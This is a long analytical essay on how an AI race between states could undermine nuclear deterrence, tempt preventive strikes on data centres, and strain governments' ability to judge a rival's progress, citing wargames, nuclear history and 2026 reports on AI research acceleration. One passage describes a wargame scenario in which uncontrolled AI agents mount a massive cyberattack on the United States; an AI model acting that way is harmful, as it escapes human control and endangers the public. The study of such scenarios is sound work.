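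The calculation depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose the attacker also has a cyberweapon with a 50 per cent chance of stopping every launch order. The chance that the victim fires nothing back then rises from 5 to about 52 per cent, even though the attacker is no better at destroying warheads.

The same thing happens if the warheads share hiding places. In each row below, any given warhead still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the warheads in a group survive or perish together:

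| How the 300 warheads are grouped | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 300 separate warheads | 3 | 5% |
| 30 groups of 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 3 submarines with 100 each | 3 | 97% |
| One weakness common to all | 3 | 99% |

The average stays the same, but the chance of complete success rises from 5 to 99 per cent. A state's safety therefore depends on how many separate failures it would take to disarm it, which may be far fewer than its number of warheads. Keeping missiles in silos, in submarines and on aircraft, with separate ways of sending orders, helps prevent a single failure from disabling them all. So does the letter of last resort. Britain, which has only submarines, relies more heavily on their staying hidden.

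A single failure in the attacker's plan can also spare many warheads at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a mistake in its simulations, or a trick by the victim, lets half the warheads survive. The average number of survivors rises from three to about eighteen. Since the attacker cannot test the plan, it has no good way to show that the chance is one in a thousand rather than one in ten. Fearon's point about testing therefore still applies when the warheads share a weakness, but the attacker may overlook it. A government that thinks it has found one way to disable all the warheads may be less cautious than one that has to hunt down 300 separate targets.

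An attacker might also settle for less than complete success. A forthcoming manuscript by Coates, which Patell and Guest describe, holds that a decisive strategic advantage requires pushing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. Coates concludes that this would require demanding technical conditions and is unlikely even if only one state had powerful AI. But what counts as unacceptable is a political judgement, and Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about it among nuclear strategists. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining tenth would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed the other school, which sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If AI made it possible to limit losses to two cities, an American president might take more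 risks in a crisis even without a splendid first strike, and a rival would have to allow for that.

### Whether a lead would last, and whether anyone would use it

A laggard might also still be able to retaliate because the leader's advantage is too small or does not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that very advanced AI might give a state a decisive advantage over a rival that had only today's AI, but perhaps not over one just a step behind. It also argues that, with current security, AI companies cannot prevent states from stealing their models. A successful theft could erase a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. This has no close parallel with missiles, because a state that steals the design of a missile submarine still has to build it.

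A stolen model also has limits. The thief needs enough chips to run it, and the leader keeps improving its own model after the theft. If AI is speeding up AI research, a gap of a few months could widen quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that, beyond a certain point, a leader could keep or extend its advantage indefinitely. By then the leader might also have built satellites and interceptors, which a thief would not get by copying the model.

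The loser's ability to retaliate therefore depends partly on the form of the leader's advantage. An advantage based on a vast building programme would be hard to steal, but it would take years to build and rivals would notice. One based on software could appear quickly and in secret, but a rival might steal it or fix the weakness it exploited. The worst case for the loser is a software advantage that the leader uses within weeks, before anyone can copy it.

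The state leading an AI race might not launch a disarming strike even if it could. The United States had the only atomic bombs for a time after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and partly to their wish to avoid another war and the blame for starting it. A disarming strike today might mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on the basis of an AI system's prediction that the strike would work. Winter-Levy adds that technical superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or over the Taliban. Armed forces also need time to test new technology and revise their plans, which would slow the leading state down even if the technology changed overnight.

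The American nuclear monopoly is encouraging evidence, but it is only one case, and a laggard could hardly stake its survival on it. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. That would weaken one of the strongest reasons for restraint. The leader might also get much of what it wanted by negotiation, without attacking, if it could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

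### When the belief is enough

Fearon thinks a planned, cold-blooded first strike is unlikely, even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. That fear depends on what governments believe about their weapons. Rendall and colleagues likewise observe that groundless worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike.

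A leader may wrongly believe that it can disarm its rival. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people expect too much of a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. If an AI system appears to have located every one of the rival's submarines, the leader could therefore be most confident in that result when it has the least experience with the system. It might then take risks in a crisis that it would avoid if it understood the system better.

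A laggard may make the opposite mistake and believe that its forces are exposed when they are not. Horowitz argues that the less confidence a state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways, for instance by accepting less reliability in exchange for speed. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do this than the United States. A frightened state might also let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or move its mobile launchers faster, and Winter-Levy warns that such steps make accidents more likely even where they protect the deterrent. In Schelling's terms, these steps raise P. Kimball (2026) says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence.

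It would be hard to convince a laggard that it is mistaken. Schelling advised visibly giving up the power of surprise, but a leader that cannot find the laggard's submarines has no simple way to prove this. Opening its tracking systems to inspection would show the laggard how to evade them, and the laggard might suspect the leader of hiding a better system.

Ellsberg's formula for critical risk shows how a government's belief that it could not retaliate could make it more willing to strike first. Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −80 and being struck first at −100. It does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. Now suppose it becomes convinced that its rival's AI has found its submarines. It then expects that being struck first would leave it unable to retaliate and at the rival's mercy, which it values at −200. The threshold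 falls to 40 per cent, even if the belief is wrong and the submarines are safe.

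## Whether states would attack a rival's AI programme

A government that fears what a rival's AI might do to its submarines could attack the AI programme first, while the system is unfinished and the government's own nuclear forces still work. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, as IAPS summarises them, forecast that great powers will forcibly stop each other from racing to superintelligence, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres and energy infrastructure. In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, examine the political consequences, and conclude that the probability of war is low.

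### What an attacker would have to believe

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash think determine the pressure to attack:

- the expected shift in the balance of power,
- how well an attack would work,
- what an attack would cost, and
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The expected shift in power matters because a state has little reason to fight over a small or temporary disadvantage. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS on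 competition between the United States and China, gives a reason to expect slower change. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power by finding valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail.

The value of a strike that only delays a rival's programme depends on what the attacker could do with the extra time. For example, an attacker that is eighteen months behind would still be six months behind after delaying its rival by a year.

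The victim could also attack the aggressor's data centres in return, because an attack on data centres, unlike a first strike on bombers, would leave its missiles and cyber units intact. If each side's attack set the other back a year, they would have fought a war without changing the gap between them. Fear of losing its own data centres is therefore a poor reason for a state to attack its rival's first, since doing so wouldn't protect its own. Schelling's reciprocal fear would apply more directly if AI already controlled the weapons, or if one side were so close to building AGI that retaliation would come too late.

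The likely consequences of attacking are the best reason to expect restraint. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless. Training a model looks less threatening than massing troops on a border, so the attacker would have trouble persuading its allies, or its own public, that it had acted in self-defence.

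A covert attack might be less risky for the attacker than an open one. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller points out that everyone would know who had launched a large military strike, but that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay covert. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. However, an operation small enough to hide may be too small to set back a national programme for long.

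Finally, leaders have to expect that a stronger rival would use its strength against them, by attacking or dictating terms. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few people in London thought the Americans would use their new power to threaten Britain's survival. Chinese and American leaders are much more suspicious of each other.

Burdette and Demelash think that leaders might gamble on war only if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without setting off a general war that might destroy them anyway.

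Some invented numbers show why it matters that leaders hold these beliefs together. Let a be the chance that the rival's AGI gives it a decisive lead, h the chance that the rival would use the lead to ruin the other state, and e the chance that an attack would prevent this. Suppose that ruin at the rival's hands and a general war would each cost 100, and that even a contained attack would cost 2. If w is the chance that the attack leads to general war, attacking is better than waiting when

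w < (a × h × e) − 0.02

| What the leader believes | a | h | e | Highest risk of general war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical about AGI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| Convinced that AGI is decisive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Also convinced that the rival is hostile | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Also convinced that an attack would work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 63% |

Because the three chances multiply, a serious doubt about any one of them keeps the acceptable risk fairly low, which supports the view that war is unlikely. If the leader thinks a general war would be twice as bad as ruin at the rival's hands, the limits also halve. But a government could move from the top row to the bottom by changing its mind, even if neither side's weapons changed.

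Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments, because persuading leaders that AI is immensely powerful may make those leaders more willing to attack. Clark notes that most people would think it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but doesn't think this settles the matter.

### Why the leader might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their study, reaches the same conclusion. Much of the discussion of AI and war instead concerns a desperate laggard, usually China, attacking American data centres.

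The four variables may partly explain this. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, whereas a laggard has to act on a forecast about a system that nobody has built. The leader might also be able to use AGI to plan the attack and to defend itself against retaliation, which would make the attack more effective and less harmful to the leader. And the rival would not yet have an AGI to retaliate with.

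On the other hand, the leader has the least to fear. It could respond to a rival's progress by improving its own system, and a rival that acquired AGI a year later might still be well behind. The reasoning therefore depends on the leader expecting its monopoly to be both very valuable and easy to lose. According to its abstract, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on the geopolitical risks of the race, considers how American and Chinese leaders would respond if a competitor seemed about to win, or if their own state had won and then faced a challenge to its dominance.

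If Burdette and Demelash are right, the United States should worry about its own temptations as well as China's. However, they only rank the two risks relative to each other and don't estimate the size of either, beyond saying that war is unlikely.

### The argument that racing invites attack

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the risk of attack is higher, starting from a premise used by advocates of an American race, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race for this reason must expect China and Russia to reach the same conclusion and see an American project as a threat to their survival. They do not argue for the premise itself.

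On their account, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. First, its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but a large project would leave traces in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Third, China might think its chances of winning were good enough not to risk an attack, but that would require a very close race, and the United States would lose the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

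Espionage makes the predicament worse. If China can steal the American research, the United States does not get much of a lead. Better security could prevent the theft, but China would then have a stronger reason to attack the project.

A slow rise would not necessarily bring a state dominance because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, the losing state would see it coming and could intervene long before its rival had a decisive advantage. They think superintelligence is likely to be decisive only if it brings a very rapid jump in military capability, which rivals might not see in time.

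Their three conditions leave out the possibility that China understands the danger, sees the project, expects to lose and still does not attack. It might think that a strike would fail, or that the American response would be worse than living with an American superintelligence. The United States would still have a working nuclear arsenal at the time of the strike, whereas the harm from superintelligence would come later, if at all. Katzke and Futerman answer that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited. They mention that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes, and they think that non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely because such options seem less likely to bring full retaliation. They therefore disagree with Burdette and Demelash largely about w, the chance that an attack would lead to general war.

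Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in his chapter for the Perry World House collection that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent or building an unstoppable cyber weapon. He thinks it might act even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though by the usual definition it would be preventive.

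Brundage argues that the Cold War is a poor guide to how calmly governments would behave. Relations between the superpowers became fairly stable only after years of work on strategic ideas, diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces. The strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months, as it regularly does among companies. If leaders believed they were about to pass a point of no return, they would have little time to check whether they were right.

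He also describes a *flash war*, named after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would respond to each other faster than people could follow, and could cause great harm before anyone intervened. Such a war could start without either government deciding to attack the other's AI programme. Competition would still add to the danger, because a government that feared falling behind would be more willing to automate its forces.

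Haste could also prevent an attack. A government with only a few weeks to act would have to identify the important sites, decide what to do about retaliation and persuade its officials, all while unsure whether the threat was real. Brundage makes a stronger case that haste would lead to a bad decision than that it would lead a government to choose war.

Rendall and colleagues take a position between these. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, which makes preventive war less likely but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely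 if the rival's leading systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The Cuban missile crisis is a mixed precedent for attacking a rival's AI programme. President Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. The blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to withdraw the missiles, and the United States could watch from the air as ships carried them home. A government that promised to give up a trained model would find it harder to prove that it had kept no copies.

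Rendall and colleagues also describe how the race could lead to war without a planned attack on data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. The race would make those chips more valuable and worsen a dispute that could already bring the two countries to war. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger, because a state might enter the confrontation confident of its strength, not knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

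### Nuclear programmes that states bombed or left alone

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear programmes several times since 1945. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman did not attempt this. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. NSC-68, a major US strategy paper of 1950, argued that an atomic attack was unlikely to make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

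Some officers disagreed. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College after he told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. By then the chance to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons had passed. The Soviets had tested a bomb in August 1949, although American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. By the end of 1954, President Eisenhower's government had formally rejected preventive war.

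The United States considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against it, or would accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the military balance and that an attack might delay the programme by only a few years. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later.

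The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after its troops had fought Chinese forces on their shared border. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack. China already had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviets did not attack.

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981, before the reactor began operating. Iraq was fighting Iran and did not retaliate. It then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium. American aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991, but inspectors later found that much of the programme had escaped the bombing. Historians dispute whether the 1981 attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

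Iran's nuclear programme has been the target of both sabotage and open attack. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them, and no war followed. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It also fired on an American base in Qatar, after giving warning.

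American officials disagreed about how long the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An early intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before. In February 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again.

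| Target | What it could do in return | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1945–54** | Overrun much of Western Europe, and use nuclear weapons after 1949 | The United States did not attack |
| **China, 1963–64** | Fight a large war in Asia | The United States did not attack |
| **China, 1969** | Fight a large war and use a few nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union did not attack |
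| **Iraq, 1981** | Very little while it was fighting Iran | Israel attacked |
| **Iran, 2025** | Fire missiles at Israel and at American bases | Israel and the United States attacked |

In these cases, governments attacked when they thought they could bear the response. The United States and China could do each other far more damage today than Iran could do to Israel, so the record supports Burdette and Demelash. It also gives some support to their emphasis on beliefs, since American officials were less inclined to attack China's nuclear programme when they thought a Chinese bomb would change little.

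The same record gives less support to their view that a state is most likely to attack to preserve a monopoly. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack to preserve it. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, fits the view better, because its attacks on Iraq and Iran helped it remain the only such state in its region.

Five cases cannot settle the matter, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in some ways that make an attack less likely and others that make it more likely. An attack would be harder to justify because superintelligence is still a prediction, whereas by 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. But American leaders had years to debate the Soviet and Chinese programmes, and they could expect that a new nuclear power would not be able to disarm them on the day of its first test. A leader who believed the boldest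 claims about superintelligence would expect to have less time to decide, and would fear being disarmed as soon as a rival succeeded.

Iraq's response is also a warning about what might follow a successful strike. A state that lost its main data centres might rebuild in smaller, better-hidden sites and refuse any inspection. Its rival would gain time but find it harder to tell how quickly the programme was recovering.

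### Data centres in the war of 2026

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Data centres have therefore become military targets, and a state much weaker than the United States can strike a leading American company's data centres, at least those near its own territory.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about preventive war. Iran was already fighting when it hit the data centres, so it did not have to decide whether they were worth starting a war over. The sites were also in third countries. China would face a very different decision in choosing whether to attack a training site in Texas during peacetime. The Iranian case is more relevant to a war that starts for some other reason, for example over Taiwan, in which both sides might add AI facilities to their target lists.

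### What players do in exercises

No state has had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI programme, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of radically transformative AI, players represent governments and technology companies. The organisers had run 43 games over four years when they published their findings in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that they regularly saw players who were behind turn to direct military conflict. The organisers thought a state that was behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its autonomy once a rival deployed the technology.

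This result conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's ranking, since the attackers were trying to stop a leader, not to preserve their own monopoly. It also suggests a remedy, which is an agreement about what the winner could do to everyone else. The players had none. But they started from the premise that AI would transform the world, which real leaders may not accept. In the invented numbers above, the players begin with a high value of a.

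Each of RAND's Day After AGI exercises takes two hours and has ten to sixteen participants, who need no preparation. In many, the participants play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants face a crisis in two turns and advise the President on how to respond.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. At the usual size, six runs would involve 60 to 96 people. In the first turn, participants learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

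Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that could destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

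These findings fit Burdette and Demelash's claim that the danger depends on what leaders believe, since participants who saw the same intelligence reports recommended nearly opposite policies. Predd and colleagues also found that participants wanted a way to tell quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage, which suggests that many were unsure of the belief their advice depended on. However, "countering" China's progress can mean measures short of an attack, such as tighter chip controls, so the exercise is not evidence that Americans in this position would choose to attack.

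Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which the United States suffers a massive cyberattack and cannot tell who is responsible. About a week later in the game, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on finding out quickly who had done it.

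Covert sabotage could be a risky way to slow a rival's AI programme. The attacker might escape blame, but in a tense race each government would already have a suspect in mind, so the victim might blame the wrong country or treat an accident as an attack.

### What role-play can show

Exercises are good for finding out which questions people ask, what information they lack and which options they have overlooked. Smith and colleagues recommend them for problems whose important factors are still unclear, and use theirs mainly to identify what the government should prepare. Repeating a scenario with different groups also shows whether a response was peculiar to one of them.

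Wargames are a poor way to estimate the probability of war. If none of six groups recommended an attack, the chance of attack could still be as high as about 39 per cent per crisis, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if the groups were a random sample of real governments. With 43 groups, the upper limit would fall to about 7 per cent. Running more games would not solve the larger problem, which is that the players are not heads of government and nobody dies if they are wrong. Some may take risks they would never take in office, while others may be more cautious because colleagues are watching.

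The Day After format is also limited as a way to study reciprocal fear, because the players all act as American officials and the organisers write the Chinese side. The players can show how fear of China affects American choices, but there is no Chinese team to become frightened in turn. Intelligence Rising comes closer to capturing reciprocal fear because its teams respond to one another.

A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States conduct an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes has said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres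 over how China might use them in future would be reckless.

Such an exercise could make an attack less likely if it showed officials how little a strike would gain and how badly it might end. But Chinese planners can read the recommendation too, and they cannot know whether the Americans are rehearsing a strike to understand the danger or to be ready to carry one out. The cautious assumption would be that the Americans are getting ready.

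## False alarms and missed breakthroughs

A state that fears a breakout has to judge from outside how close its rival is to one. In Schelling's warning model, a radar operator who is quicker to report bombers also mistakes more seagulls for bombers. The operator knows what a bomber looks like, but nobody has seen a breakout in AI, so an analyst has to guess what one would look like as well as whether one is happening.

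AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of each kind of mistake. In the false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the programme, and China may retaliate. In the missed breakthrough, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before Washington responds. A government determined never to miss a breakthrough has to act on weaker evidence, so it will sabotage more projects because of false alarms.

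### What a rival can watch

Most of the available signs concern either what goes into an AI programme or what its owner chooses to show:

| Sign | What an observer can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Roughly how much computing a state could do | Whether the chips will train new models or serve customers |
| **Data centres** | Where the computing happens and how fast it is growing | Which algorithms are running inside |
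| **Power use** | Whether a site is busy | What it is busy with |
| **Hiring** | Which problems a developer takes seriously | Whether its researchers have solved them |
| **Published results** | The methods and scores that developers want others to see | What they have held back |
| **Released models** | What a system can do, since anyone can test it | How much better the unreleased models are |

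Chips, data centres and power are hard to hide, but they reveal little about how well a developer uses them. An improvement that halves the computing needed to train a model has about the same effect as doubling the number of chips, yet it may consist of a few lines of code that satellites couldn't detect. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that governments track new algorithms and architectures and more efficient use of data as closely as they track hardware, though it doesn't explain how they could.

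Its main real example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The surprise came partly from inattention, because DeepSeek had published a technical report on the underlying model weeks earlier. A secret military programme would not publish such a report, but a halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

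The work is also spread over many organisations. According to AI Frontiers, at least a dozen American labs are developing advanced models, and several of them have more than one site. It argues that Chinese spies have the easier job, because security at American labs is lax while leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government. But Chinese firms release more of their models for anyone to download.

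Spying can make a rival more nervous, since an agent who can measure a programme's progress can probably also steal from it. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress, so its rival may discount reassuring evidence even when it is true.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November 2026, two American companies let outsiders see more of their progress than a foreign intelligence service normally could, but the evidence was still hard to interpret.

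The first company was Anthropic, which admitted staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

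The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index's growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. A foreign government would want it for that reason, and also to judge how worried to be. Even full access would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to put it together.

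People who saw only the public version reached very different conclusions:

- In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.
- The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggested that Anthropic was getting a boost from training models to reason, which OpenAI had got in 2024. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time.
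- A forum user redrew METR's graph in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump followed by a milder acceleration also fitted quite well.

A government watching from abroad could take the same report as evidence that a competitor is catching up or that a breakout is imminent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from the report's redactions that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make, and a suspicious intelligence service could easily infer the same. Mowshowitz also argues that someone who looked only at released models could still see a steady trend with one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. A rival that tested every model on the market might therefore miss the acceleration.

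Recruiting a few insiders might not help much. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

### No agreed line

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide what counts as a breakout, and there is no agreed threshold. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how capable the leader's models are and how the other side could still respond, so a test score alone would not be enough to tell.

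Anthropic's experience with a much simpler threshold is not encouraging. Its safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress that fast and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

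In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The threshold was numerical, and the company had written it for its own programme and could check it against its own data. Two rival governments trying to agree on when a lead becomes decisive would have none of these advantages.

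### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of its *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. The company measures it after the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

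*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

There is a more ordinary explanation for this drop, although it looks like the kind of signal that a government would want its analysts to report at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity that it had been unable to use before. If so, much of the drop came from clearing a backlog and may not continue. gw does not insist on this explanation, only that METR should have considered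 it as the default.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into units, and it may not have corrected for this.

Loss would also have been a poor measure of progress in the years before the drop. Mowshowitz observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An analyst who relied on it would have concluded that OpenAI was stuck, when the company was making rapid progress by training models to reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability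 index and o3 scored 149.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with loss breaking its trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis about the cause, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. A foreign analyst would have to decide which measure to believe before knowing why they diverged.

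Pachocki hoped that developers would use loss to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to seek gains from reinforcement learning instead. The same would happen if a rival government used loss as its alarm, because developers who knew which measure might provoke an attack would have reason to make progress that it did not register.

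### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the state that receives the alarm. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is attempting a breakout, and that monitoring catches 90 per cent of breakouts but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one.

In 1,000 such years there would be 20 breakouts, and the monitors would catch 18 of them. They would also give 98 false alarms in the 980 other years. After an alarm, the chance that a breakout is really under way is therefore

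18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5 per cent

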